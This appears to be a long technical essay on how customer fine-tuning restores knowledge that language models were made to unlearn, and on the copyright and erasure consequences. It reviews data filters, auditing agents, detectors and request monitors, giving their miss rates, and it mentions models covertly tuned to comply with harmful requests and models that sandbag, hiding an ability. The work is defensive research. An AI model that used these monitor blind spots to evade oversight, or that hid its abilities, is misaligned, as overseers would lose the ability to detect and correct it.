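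In an earlier lawsuit over Google Books, authors argued that hackers might steal the full scans. The court found Google's security impressive and the risk hypothetical, but it accepted that poorly secured copies could harm the market enough to outweigh a worthwhile purpose. Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, apply the same reasoning to language models. They argue that a developer may have failed to secure its copies if a customer can extract long passages, and that safeguards that once satisfied a court might no longer do so after researchers find a way past them. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office also counted effective limits on outputs in a developer's favour.

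In 2023, OpenAI told the Copyright Office that its models don't store copies of the information they learn from, and Google took a similar position. IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also argued in court that its outputs don't substantially reproduce the works at issue and that its safety measures prevent word-for-word copying.

The new results weaken the argument that safety training prevents copying, since it didn't once the researchers had fine-tuned the models. They do less to weaken the argument that the weights contain no copies. Whether the weights contain a "copy" is partly a legal question, because nobody could open GPT-4o's weights and find *Coraline* as a readable file. A court could hold that weights are a copy if someone can reproduce the book from them, or it could require something more direct.

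OpenAI's case may settle part of this. On 4 September 2026, the company asked a federal court in New York to rule that its training was fair use. The litigation combines claims by authors, the *New York Times* and other publishers. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of works at issue at 10.8 million. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that OpenAI and Microsoft say their models "learn" from works and don't reproduce them, and that Judge Sidney Stein has accepted 56 briefs from outside parties. Stein had not ruled as of mid-November.

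One of those parties, the law professor Matthew Sag, supports OpenAI. He argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that courts should look at a model's outputs under realistic conditions to judge whether training is transformative. On the other side, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that OpenAI and Microsoft are wrong to rely on *Kadrey* and *Bartz*.

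If Stein adopts a test of realistic conditions, each side could use the experiments with books. The researchers fine-tuned two of the models through ordinary commercial services for a believable purpose, and training on Woolf's novels was enough to bring out text from Atwood's. A company building a writing assistant could therefore receive copied passages without looking for them. Of GPT-4o's copied runs of more than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different passage than the one in the summary.

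However, the summaries were unusually detailed. Each was about half as long as its passage and followed the order of the original sentences, and the models made 100 attempts at every passage. Someone trying to read a novel this way without paying for it would first need a copy to write such detailed summaries. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that the models retain books than that customers use the models to avoid buying them.

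IBTimes UK reports that in January 2026 Judge Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. These could show how often ordinary users receive copied text, but probably not what fine-tuned models produce, because customers usually build those models into their own products.

### Later rulings in the US and abroad

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. It held that ROSS Intelligence, a legal research company, had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright in its Westlaw summaries by training a rival search tool on them. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* notes that the tool returned existing passages from judgments and couldn't write new text. The court itself distinguished the tool from generative AI on this basis, so its decision doesn't determine how judges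 should treat a generative model that recites a book.

Anthropic's settlement in *Bartz* also leaves the issue open. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated copies, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. According to The Rio Times, the agreement covers conduct up to 25 August 2025 but not the models' output, so an author whose book a Claude model reproduced could still sue over that output.

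In India, the news agency ANI asked the Delhi High Court for a preliminary order against OpenAI and lost. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that ANI had prompted ChatGPT to reproduce its articles word for word but couldn't show the court a single such copy. Most of the articles also dated from after the models' training. The court will return to the question of stored text in the main proceedings. ANI's failure to get copies through prompts wouldn't rule out that the models store its articles, since untuned GPT-4o also reproduced almost nothing in the tests on books.

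In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), an English court found no infringement in the UK because Stability AI's image generator didn't store its training data. Liu and colleagues think the judge might have decided differently given proof that the weights retained copies. They argue that such proof would expose a developer to claims wherever it makes the model available, even if it trained the model legally in another country. The argument seems strongest for open-weight models, because people in each country can download the weights. A closed-weight model might answer British users while its weights stay on a server in the United States, and a court would have to decide whether that brings a copy into Britain.

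### What a duty to erase would require

A person who invokes the "right to be forgotten" wants a company to delete their data, so a finding of fair use would not resolve their request. For a language model, deletion could mean that the model must stop producing the data or that its weights must no longer contain it, and fine-tuning makes both requirements harder to meet.

If the duty concerns outputs, a provider could comply for its base model with refusal training, then breach the duty when a customer's fine-tuning undoes that training. To prevent this, the provider would have to check every tuned model for the person's data or filter all the models' answers. But a filter can only recognise the data if the provider keeps some record of it. Liu and colleagues infer from Gemini's filter that Google keeps copies of the books it blocks. A filter might use coded fingerprints instead of readable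 text, but a company that has promised to erase someone's address would still be storing a way to identify it.

If the duty concerns the weights, an ordinary test of the model's answers can't establish compliance. A better test would check whether further training brings the data back more readily than it would in a model that had never seen the data. *Sleeping Secrets* reports such a comparison, using names and email addresses from the Enron company's archive. The researchers attached adapters trained on the model's own output to two matched models, only one of which had previously learned the addresses. Recovery rose from 42% to 63% in the model that had learned them and didn't rise in the other. The gain therefore depended on that earlier learning and not on the adapters alone.

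A regulator could adopt that comparison as a standard, but it would be expensive to apply because a company can't train a second copy of a large model for every person who asks for erasure. The company could instead plant invented personal records in some training runs, unlearn them and measure whether fine-tuning restores them. This would test the unlearning method but not each request. The experiments in *Sleeping Secrets* used small models of at most four billion weights. Recovery was much weaker when the data had no pattern, so the results for email addresses, which often follow from a person's name, may not apply to phone numbers.

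An erasure request is also harder to handle if it arrives after, say, a thousand customers have trained adapters on the same base model. The provider can unlearn the person's data from the base, but each adapter was fitted to the old weights and may work less well with the new ones. If the provider keeps the old base running for existing customers, it is still using a model that contains the data. If it moves them all to the new base, it has to test the old adapters again, because an adapter that helped the old model recall the data might also help the new one if unlearning only suppressed the data.

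## Screening data, auditing tuned models and monitoring their use

Signs that a fine-tuning job has restored unlearned knowledge can appear in the uploaded data, in the tuned model's answers before release, or in the customer's later requests. Most research on these checks is about models that have stopped refusing harmful requests, so its results apply only partly to relearning.

### What a data filter can catch

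When Microsoft rejects a training file on Azure, it names the categories of harm it found, such as violence, self-harm or hate. None of these categories would cover a file of virology exercises.

Such filters can miss a lot, even for the problem they target. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran OpenAI's moderation tool on eight datasets that make a model harmful. It flagged nothing in most of them. In the two with the most flags, the flagged examples came from HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset used in both. The tool flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, including a passage musing about death. It flagged none of the planted examples that made up 1% of one of the two datasets.

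A provider could instead reject any upload about the unlearned subject. That would turn away legitimate biology customers and still let through text that has a similar form but covers other topics. Yoon and colleagues found that such text could restore unlearned names.

*DataShield* (2026) proposes judging each example by its likely effect on the model. The method measures how far the example shifts the model's activations along a "compliance direction", which is associated with going along with requests, and filters out examples that would weaken refusals. It can identify such examples even when they look harmless to a reader.

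A provider could build a similar filter for relearning, since it has both the forget set and the weights. The gradient formula given earlier estimates how much one training step on an uploaded example would lower the loss on a forgotten fact. The provider would have to add up these estimates over the whole file. If each of 1,000 examples lowers the loss by only 0.002, no single example stands out, but together they lower it by about 2, enough to raise the probability of the right answer from 10% to 74%. The estimate becomes less accurate as training changes the weights and therefore the gradients, so it can't replace a test of the finished model.

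*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a study by Davies, Winsor and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that defences that judge training examples or requests one at a time are fundamentally limited in the misuse they can prevent.

### An agent that audits the tuned model

Egler and colleagues gave the job of checking to an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and decide what to do next. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could do the following:

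- read individual training examples, or have another model summarise the whole file in chunks;
- put the same question to the model before and after tuning;
- run a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts, either as written or adapted to patterns it had noticed in the customer's data;
- write and run Python code.

It could use these tools in any order, and finished by giving the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

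The team tested it on 13 models they tuned through OpenAI's own service. Eight were adversarial, based on published attacks. The other five were benign and were trained on a general instruction dataset, HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and examples of insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

The table shows the share of audits in which the agent flagged an adversarial model when the team set the threshold to allow a given rate of false alarms on benign models.

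| Tools allowed | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, plain benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
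| Data, questions, adapted benchmark, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent learned little by questioning the models without seeing the data, because several of the adversarial models behaved normally unless asked in the right way. Seeing the data helped it work out what to ask. Replacing the plain benchmark with the adapted one raised the detection rate without false alarms from 1.9% to 45.3%. The summaries helped the agent find a small amount of harmful data in a large file.

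Extra tools could also make the results worse, because the agent became better at finding faults in benign models. Some of these faults were real; the Kashmiri model, for example, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. The agent also gave high scores to the model trained on proteins and disease because it thought the model was supplying false medical information. This matters for a provider that has unlearned hazardous biology, because customers with ordinary biology data are the ones it will most need to judge correctly.

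The best detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 56.2%, or 90 of 160 audits of adversarial models. The 1% is one false alarm in 100 audits, and a threshold strict enough to remove it would have cut detection to 6.2%. Even if the 100 audits had been independent, one false alarm would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, and they weren't independent because they covered only five models. The 56.2% is also the highest of nine results on the same 13 models, so some of its lead may be luck.

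Repeating the audit made the agent more reliable. In one variant, another agent read the reports of ten audits, investigated for itself and gave the final score. With only the data and questions, this raised detection without false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%. A single audit with those two tools cost about $1, against an average of $120 for the fine-tuning, so a dozen would add about a tenth to the cost of a job. Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and a current model might do considerably better. OpenAI's o3, given the same two tools, detected 16.6% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet.

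Automatic tests of tuned models have already caused trouble for ordinary customers. In a forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that a version of GPT-4.1 mini, tuned to plan data analyses, had failed OpenAI's safety tests. The developer then repeated the training with the same settings on an earlier dataset whose model had passed, and the new model failed too. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

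### Why most flags would be wrong

OpenAI's customers trained hundreds of thousands of models, so it is reasonable to ask what the agent would do with 100,000 jobs. Suppose 100 of them are adversarial. At the rates in the study, the agent would catch about 56 and miss 44. It would also flag 1% of the 99,900 benign jobs, which is 999. If $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false-positive rate and $p$ the share of jobs that are adversarial, the share of flags that are right is

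$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.562 \times 0.001}{0.562 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 5.3\%$$

or roughly one in twenty.

The provider couldn't reasonably ban every customer the agent flagged. It could have people review the flags, but at half an hour each, all 1,055 would take about 530 hours. The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on how common adversarial jobs are, which providers don't publish. If there were 1,000 among the 100,000 jobs instead of 100, about 36% of the flags would be correct.

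Better detection alone wouldn't solve this. If the agent caught all 100 adversarial jobs but also flagged 1% of the others, only 9% of its flags would be right. If it caught just 56 of the 100 but flagged only 0.1% of the others, 36% would be right. A study with 100 benign audits can't measure a false alarm rate that low, but a provider could measure it by running the agent on thousands of old jobs that the provider has good reason to think were harmless.

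### Detectors from 2026

Several newer methods more directly compare the model before and after tuning. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs both versions on the same 10 to 30 prompts and compares their activations in a middle layer. A second, smaller network breaks the difference into separate features, and the method discards those that mostly reflect writing style. The size of what remains is the model's score.

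Parekh tuned models on medical advice, some of it harmful. In the main test, on a model with half a billion weights, the score separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly when only 1% of the examples were harmful. A method based on the model's written answers detected no contamination until the share reached 7.5%. Tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random text didn't raise the score. The method based on the score worked less well on one of the other three models. All four models were small, with fewer than three billion weights.

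Its suggested threshold would still produce many false alarms. Parekh puts the false-alarm rate on clean models below 2.5%, which could mean almost 2,500 false flags among 99,900 benign jobs. Even if the provider also caught all 100 adversarial jobs, only about 4% of the flags would be correct. A provider could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss some of the less obvious adversarial jobs.

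Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, make the tuned model describe what it has learned. They trained many copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behaviour, then trained one adapter that makes every copy report its own behaviour. They tested it on nine new models covertly trained to comply with harmful requests. The procedure identified the behaviour in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. Each run allowed five guesses, so the figure isn't comparable with the 56.2% from the auditing agent. In separate tests on smaller models, accuracy rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion, which is encouraging for the much larger models that companies sell.

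The behaviours these adapters learned to report did not include recovered knowledge. The closest case is sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability. With the adapter, two sandbagging models mentioned something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, but comparable models that weren't sandbagging also did so in 15.8% of theirs. A provider could try training such an adapter on models whose unlearned knowledge it had deliberately restored.

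*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) needs only the two models' outputs. It compares their answers and next-token probabilities on a fixed list of tasks to find one where the training data has planted biased content. When the affected task was missing from the list, the method failed to identify most of the altered models. It also has trouble distinguishing planted content from the changes that ordinary tuning causes. The first weakness matters less for relearning, because the provider knows which subjects it unlearned and can put them on the list.

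### Testing for the unlearned knowledge itself

The auditing agent's instructions concern harmful behaviour, and its benchmark measures whether the model complies with harmful requests. A tuned model could refuse all 330 of the benchmark's prompts and receive a low score, even if it answered every virology question its developer had made it unlearn. To detect relearning, the provider has to test the model on the unlearned subject before and after the customer's training and compare the results.

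The provider's audit questions should differ from those it used for the unlearning. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested versions of a model that seemed to have forgotten a set of facts when asked in the wording used during unlearning. On reworded questions, their average loss on the facts was 2.82 lower than that of a model that had never learned them, so they had retained a good deal of the knowledge. For gradient ascent, NPO and a related method, between 77% and 87% of the versions tested failed this stricter check. If the model's score before the customer's training is wrongly low, the provider may blame that training for knowledge the model already had. The provider should also keep the questions private so that nobody can train on them.

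Any two measurements will differ a little by chance, so the provider needs a threshold. Suppose an unlearned model gets 28% of $n$ four-choice questions right, and that ordinary tuning merely reshuffles its guesses. The difference between the two scores then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.28 \times 0.72}{n}}$$

With 400 questions, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. If the provider wants false alarms on only one job in a thousand, the threshold must be about 3.09 standard errors, or 9.8 points. With 1,600 questions, the threshold falls to 4.9 points.

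Full recovery would be easy to detect at either threshold. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the most effective change to the model raised accuracy by at least 31 points for seven of the eight unlearning methods. Partial recovery is harder to detect, since a true rise of 8 points would exceed the threshold about 29% of the time with 400 questions and 97% with 1,600.

The average can also hide a large change in one topic. If the 1,600 questions cover ten topics equally and the score on one recovers from 28% to 68%, the overall score rises by only 4 points and the model passes. Scoring each topic separately would catch this 40-point rise, even though the threshold would have to increase to about 19 points because each topic has fewer questions and ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm.

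Fine-tuning may also make a model better at answering questions in general. To allow for this, the provider can ask the model control questions on subjects it never unlearned and subtract any improvement on those. In the news experiment described earlier, this would leave 15.7 of the 17.9 points gained on the unlearned articles. Before relying on any of these calculations, the provider should tune the unlearned model on a few hundred ordinary datasets and see how much the scores vary.

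The provider should always compare the tuned model with its original unlearned model. If it compared each result only with the one before, a customer could raise the score by 20 points over five jobs, because each 4-point rise would stay under a 4.9-point threshold.

The auditing agent's results suggest that the provider should also ask some of its questions in the style of the customer's training data, including instructions from the uploaded examples. A tuned model may show the unlearned knowledge only when a request resembles that data. An agent could adapt the questions much as Egler's agent adapted the benchmark.

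This check avoids part of the base-rate problem because it doesn't require guessing the customer's intentions. If training on harmless biology papers has restored hazardous knowledge, the flag is correct even though the customer did nothing wrong. The provider can then try to correct the model before serving it, without having to accuse anyone.

### Monitoring requests after release

A model that passes the audit may still have recovered something the questions didn't cover, so the provider also has reason to monitor how customers use it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) recognise requests on unlearned subjects by taking the difference between a model's weights before and after training and finding its main directions. While the model is running, they measure how strongly its activations point along each direction and flag requests whose measurements fall outside the usual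 range.

They tried this on three models that other researchers had unlearned, using the weight changes from the unlearning itself. The monitor flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of questions on the forgotten topics, with few false alarms. It worked better on models with planted behaviours set off by a hidden trigger, flagging 93% to 100% of triggered requests and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. Some of those models had been tuned with LoRA, which suits the method well because an adapter's change to a matrix is $BA$, so at rank 8 there are at most eight directions to monitor. None of the test models had been unlearned and then fine-tuned by a customer, which is the case a provider would need to test.

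A provider can learn little about a customer's purpose from a single question about viruses, but it may learn more from a long series. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of requests from an ordinary biology customer and 5% of requests from a customer collecting hazardous knowledge. At these rates, a flag on one request would not justify action, but over 200 requests the first customer would receive about 4 flags and the second about 10. If the provider investigates anyone with at least 10 flags, it will investigate slightly more than half of the customers collecting hazardous knowledge and 0.7% of the ordinary ones. This assumes that flags are independent, which may not hold in practice, since an honest virologist might spend a whole afternoon asking about one sensitive subject.

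To count flags across requests, the provider has to keep some record of them, but businesses such as hospitals, banks and law firms often buy access on the condition that it stores nothing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic had made business customers accept 30 days of storage to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic soon moved to soften this requirement with a programme that lets companies keep the data on their own servers or with particular cloud providers.

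OpenAI proposed a different compromise, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that earlier checks for customers with zero retention looked at each interaction separately, while the new system looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, automated systems review the content and OpenAI's staff receive only the type of risk and its severity. Customers see the full alert and can share the content if they want to appeal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes an OpenAI representative, Houze, describing requests that each look like ordinary research but together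 may indicate an attempted cyberattack.

The announcement gives no rates of detection or false alarms, and *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*, in The Indian Express, noted that OpenAI had disclosed little about the handling of false positives. The design also relies on customers who control the storage not to delete or alter what the system needs to read. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team building this kind of infrastructure, discussed encryption and remote attestation in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk at the USENIX Security conference. Remote attestation lets one party verify what software another party's machine is running. Tetali listed trust boundaries, appeals and software updates among the remaining challenges.

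By November, OpenAI had added the system to its documentation, which also refers to a technical white paper. Customers with zero retention must set up their own storage to use the system. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers. It may then keep their content encrypted and closed to human review unless the law requires such review. Where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead let staff read the requests that its classifiers flag.

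Fine-tuning jobs aren't eligible for any of these privacy options. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and job data until the customer deletes them, and keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days. A customer's privacy terms therefore don't prevent the company from screening the upload or testing the tuned model. The conflict arises over later requests to the tuned model, which go through the ordinary chat service, where approved customers can have zero retention. OpenAI built the new system for its most capable models and is closing its fine-tuning platform, so its design may matter more as an example for Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

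A provider that receives only a category and a severity in an alert can't tell whether a tuned model answered a dangerous question correctly. But because it still has the model, it can repeat the knowledge test with new questions on the subject of the alert, without reading anything the customer wrote.

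## Repeating the unlearning after the customer's training

If tests show that a customer's training has restored unlearned knowledge, a provider that still holds the weights can unlearn it again before serving the model, as Li and colleagues proposed. They didn't test this on a customer's model, but in February 2026 McKinney and colleagues tested a version that takes little compute, using an unlearning method called K-FADE.

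### Adding the same change twice

Write $W$ for the model's original weights, $u$ for the change that unlearning makes to them and $c$ for the change that the customer's training makes. The provider offers $W + u$ for fine-tuning, so the tuned model is

$$W + u + c$$

Suppressed knowledge can return because $c$ partly cancels $u$. If the provider has stored $u$, it can simply add it again:

$$W + 2u + c$$

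This requires one addition per changed weight and no further training. The result depends on how much of $u$ the customer's training had cancelled.

In the earlier toy example, a hundred facts reached the output through one shared gate. The provider lowered the gate from 1 to 0.05, so $u = -0.95$. Ten steps of the customer's training raised it to 0.90, so $c = 0.85$. Adding $u$ again gives

$$1 - 2 \times 0.95 + 0.85 = -0.05$$

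and the gate is almost exactly closed. But if another customer's training never affected the gate, then $c = 0$ and the same addition moves the gate to $-0.90$. Anything harmless that passes through the gate now comes out with its sign reversed. The repeat therefore does the most damage to customers who had restored nothing.

The provider has both changes on file, so it can estimate how much of $u$ the training cancelled:

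$$k = -\frac{c \cdot u}{u \cdot u}$$

The training cancelled all of $u$ if $k = 1$ and none of it if $k = 0$. In the toy example, $k$ is about 0.89 for the first customer, and adding $0.89u$ returns the gate to 0.05. For the second customer, $k = 0$, so the provider adds nothing.

In a real model, training might bring the knowledge back through weights that the unlearning never changed. $k$ would then stay near zero even though the model answered the forbidden questions. It would be safer than relying on $k$ to repeat the unlearning at several strengths, test each resulting model on both the unlearned subject and the customer's task, and serve the model that passes both tests with the weakest unlearning.

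The provider also has to keep track of repeated jobs. If a customer tuned the same model in five successive jobs and the provider added $u$ after each one, the final model would contain six copies of $u$, regardless of how much of $u$ the training had cancelled. The provider can avoid this by starting each new job from the weights as they were before the last addition of $u$.

### Training on the original model first

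Alternatively, the provider could train on the customer's data before unlearning anything. The customer's change is then a different one, $c_0$, because the training starts from $W$, and the provider serves

$$W + c_0 + u$$

In the toy example, unlearning after the customer's training works perfectly. The gate starts at 1 and the model already states the customer's five facts correctly, so the training leaves the gate unchanged. The provider then lowers it to 0.05. In a real model, training on related text could still strengthen the unwanted knowledge, but there would be no suppression to undo.

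This order has practical drawbacks. The customer's job runs on a model that still has the hazardous knowledge, so until the provider has added $u$, it must withhold from the customer every checkpoint and any answers the model writes during reinforcement training. The customer's adapter may also be less effective, because it has to work with a base it wasn't trained on.

The post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reported recovering a good part of the hazardous knowledge from an RMU model by editing its activations. One of RMU's authors replied that their paper had focused mostly on fine-tuning through a provider's service, where the provider can unlearn after the customer's training, and that they had therefore tested only linear probes and an automated search for prompts. The author welcomed tests against a wider range of attackers and wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning.

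The reply describes the paper's intention accurately, since the paper's diagram for closed-weight models puts unlearning between the attack and serving. But neither of the tests the reply mentions involved a customer's fine-tuning. The paper's closest evidence is from Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. After Li and colleagues unlearned hazardous knowledge from it, its MT-Bench score for conversation fell only from 7.33 to 7.20 out of 10. So unlearning can leave earlier fine-tuning largely intact, at least when that fine-tuning taught general conversation, but a customer's narrow skill in virology might not survive as well.

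| Procedure | Weights served | Work for each customer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearn, train, serve | $W + u + c$ | None | Training may cancel the unlearning |
| Unlearn, train, add the stored change again | $W + 2u + c$ | One addition, plus testing | Too strong if the training cancelled little |
| Train on the original, then add the stored change | $W + c_0 + u$ | One addition, plus testing | The job runs on the unrestricted model |
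| Unlearn, train, compute a new change $u'$ | $W + u + c + u'$ | A full unlearning run, plus testing | Cost, and damage to the customer's task |

### How K-FADE computes its change

Most unlearning methods take many small steps, each time using a few retained examples to estimate how far the model's outputs on the retain set will drift. K-FADE takes a few large steps and uses thousands of retained passages for each estimate.

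For a small change $\delta$ to the weights, the average drift, measured by the KL divergence, is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta$$

The matrix $G$, called the Gauss–Newton matrix, describes how sensitive the outputs on the retain set are to each weight and each pair of weights. Meanwhile, the forget loss rises by about $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is its gradient. Of all the changes that cause the same drift, the one proportional to $G^{-1}g$ raises the forget loss the most. K-FADE's step is therefore

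$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\frac{r}{\sqrt{g \cdot r}}, \qquad r = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g$$

The small number $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If $\lambda$ is negligible, each step causes a drift of about $\alpha^2/2$.

Suppose a model has two weights. A small increase in the first raises the forget loss twice as much as the same increase in the second, so $g = (2, 1)$. The retained behaviour is a hundred times more sensitive to the first weight, so $G$ is diagonal with entries $(100, 1)$. Plain gradient ascent changes the weights in the ratio 2 to 1. The Gauss–Newton step divides each part of the gradient by the matching sensitivity, so it changes them in the ratio 0.02 to 1. If each method causes a drift of 0.005, gradient ascent raises the forget loss by about 0.025, while the Gauss–Newton step raises it by about 0.102, roughly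 four times as much.

A model with seven billion weights would need a matrix with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. McKinney and colleagues' method, K-FAC for Distribution Erasure, uses an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each of the model's weight matrices separately. For each one it stores two much smaller tables, one describing the matrix's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs.

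For hazardous knowledge, they also changed the forget loss. If $p$ is the probability of an unwanted token, the usual loss is $-\log p$, which gives a weak push when the model is almost certain of that token. They instead used $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which gives an equally strong push however certain the model is.

They applied K-FADE to Zephyr-7B in eight steps, four for biology and four for cybersecurity, changing weights in only four of the model's layers. They compared the result with versions of the same model that other researchers had unlearned with RMU and with ELM. The table's last column gives the average drift per token in answers to 30,000 general instructions.

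| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Drift (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.20 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

The methods suppressed the hazardous knowledge equally well, but K-FADE changed the model's other answers much less. On TOFU, after a single-step version of K-FADE unlearned 10% of the invented authors, a statistical test showed no significant difference between the resulting model and one trained without those authors (p = 0.85). The test did show a significant difference for SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO (p = 0.02).

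### What happened after 200 steps

McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the three unlearned models, and the original as a control, for 200 steps. An ordinary customer's fine-tuning job can easily be that long. Each run used one of three datasets: Wikipedia text, harmless biology and virology papers, or a small part of the biology forget set.

Nearly all of the lost accuracy on WMDP-Bio returned. For RMU and ELM, even the Wikipedia text restored the models' original scores. K-FADE held up better against the Wikipedia text, but not against the biology papers or the forget set.

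K-FADE's better result on Wikipedia text may be partly due to the choice of retain set. When the team computed the biology update, they used text from the same Wikipedia collection as their retain set. The matrix $G$ is roughly an average over the gradients of that text, so K-FADE favours changes that overlap little with those gradients. Further training on the same kind of text would then do little to reverse the update. Training on other harmless data, such as a company's customer service records, might reverse more of it.

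The researchers next added the stored unlearning changes to the tuned models. This lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy again for all three methods, even in models trained on the forget set itself, and K-FADE's change lowered it the most. They conclude that a provider offering fine-tuning can maintain its unlearning cheaply this way. But they describe the unlearning as only partly restored, so some of the knowledge that training had brought back remained available.

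The paper is unclear about which weights were tested. Its formula adds the unlearning change to a model fine-tuned from the original, which gives $W + c_0 + u$. But the steps it describes for the experiment are to fine-tune the unlearned models and then "re-apply" the change, which gives $W + 2u + c$. A provider would fine-tune customers' models from the original model in the first case and from the unlearned model in the second. If the results come from $W + c_0 + u$, they support fine-tuning from the original model, but they don't show how much damage applying the unlearning change twice does.

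Doubling K-FADE's change should roughly quadruple that damage, because the predicted drift grows with the square of the change. The drift would rise from 0.029 to about 0.116, more than twice what RMU caused when applied once. This estimate assumes that the customer's training cancelled none of the original change and that the approximation still holds for a change this large.

Part of the rise in forget-set accuracy could be new learning. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning put substantial new information into the model, and training on forget-set text may do the same. The stored change still lowered the score, even though the provider had computed it before this training. If the model did learn new facts, this result would fit a shared gate, where closing the gate also blocks facts learned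 later.

After repeating the unlearning, the team measured only WMDP-Bio accuracy. A repeat that lowered this accuracy by ruining the model would look successful on this measure. Their threat model requires the tuned model to do well on the customer's data while the unlearning holds, but they don't report how well it did on that data. Their datasets were also plain text, with no task such as sorting legal documents or answering patients' questions.

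The provider can check the customer's task by holding back some of the uploaded examples. Let $a_0$ be the score on them before the customer's training, $a_1$ the score after it and $a_2$ the score after the repeat. The share of the improvement that survives is

$$\frac{a_2 - a_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

If the scores are 50%, 80% and 59%, the customer keeps 30% of the improvement and might reasonably ask for a refund.

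The experiment also covered just one model with seven billion weights, and the researchers trained all of them. Commercial services often train adapters instead, which may restore knowledge faster. McKinney and colleagues did not test customers who expect the provider to repeat the unlearning and prepare for it. Their evidence shows that repeating the unlearning is worth trying, but a provider would still need to test every model afterwards.

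### Running the unlearning afresh

A stored change is based on where the knowledge was before the customer's training. If the provider runs the unlearning again on the tuned model, the new change $u'$ can be based on where the knowledge is now. It should work better than the stored one when training has brought the knowledge back by a new route. But the result may differ from customer to customer, even with the same method and forget set.

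Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied how a model's training history affects unlearning. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on the same four datasets. These taught the models to follow instructions, answer questions about the fictional authors in TOFU, solve maths problems and refuse unsafe requests. They placed the refusal dataset first, second, third or last, and kept the other three datasets in a fixed order. They then used gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO to unlearn the refusals, applying each method in the same way to every model.

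The order of training strongly affected unlearning. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the average log probability of the refusals fell by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. Refusals learned last were the hardest to unlearn in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. For the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on maths accuracy also varied by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

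A simplified theory helps explain why. Yu and colleagues consider two linear models that learned the same data in different orders, and so start with a difference $\Delta_0$ between their weights. After $t$ steps of gradient ascent on the same forget set, the difference is

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t \Delta_0$$

where $M$ depends on the forget set and the step size. Unlearning therefore multiplies part of the original difference at every step. If the factor is 1.05, that part is 11 times as large after 50 steps.

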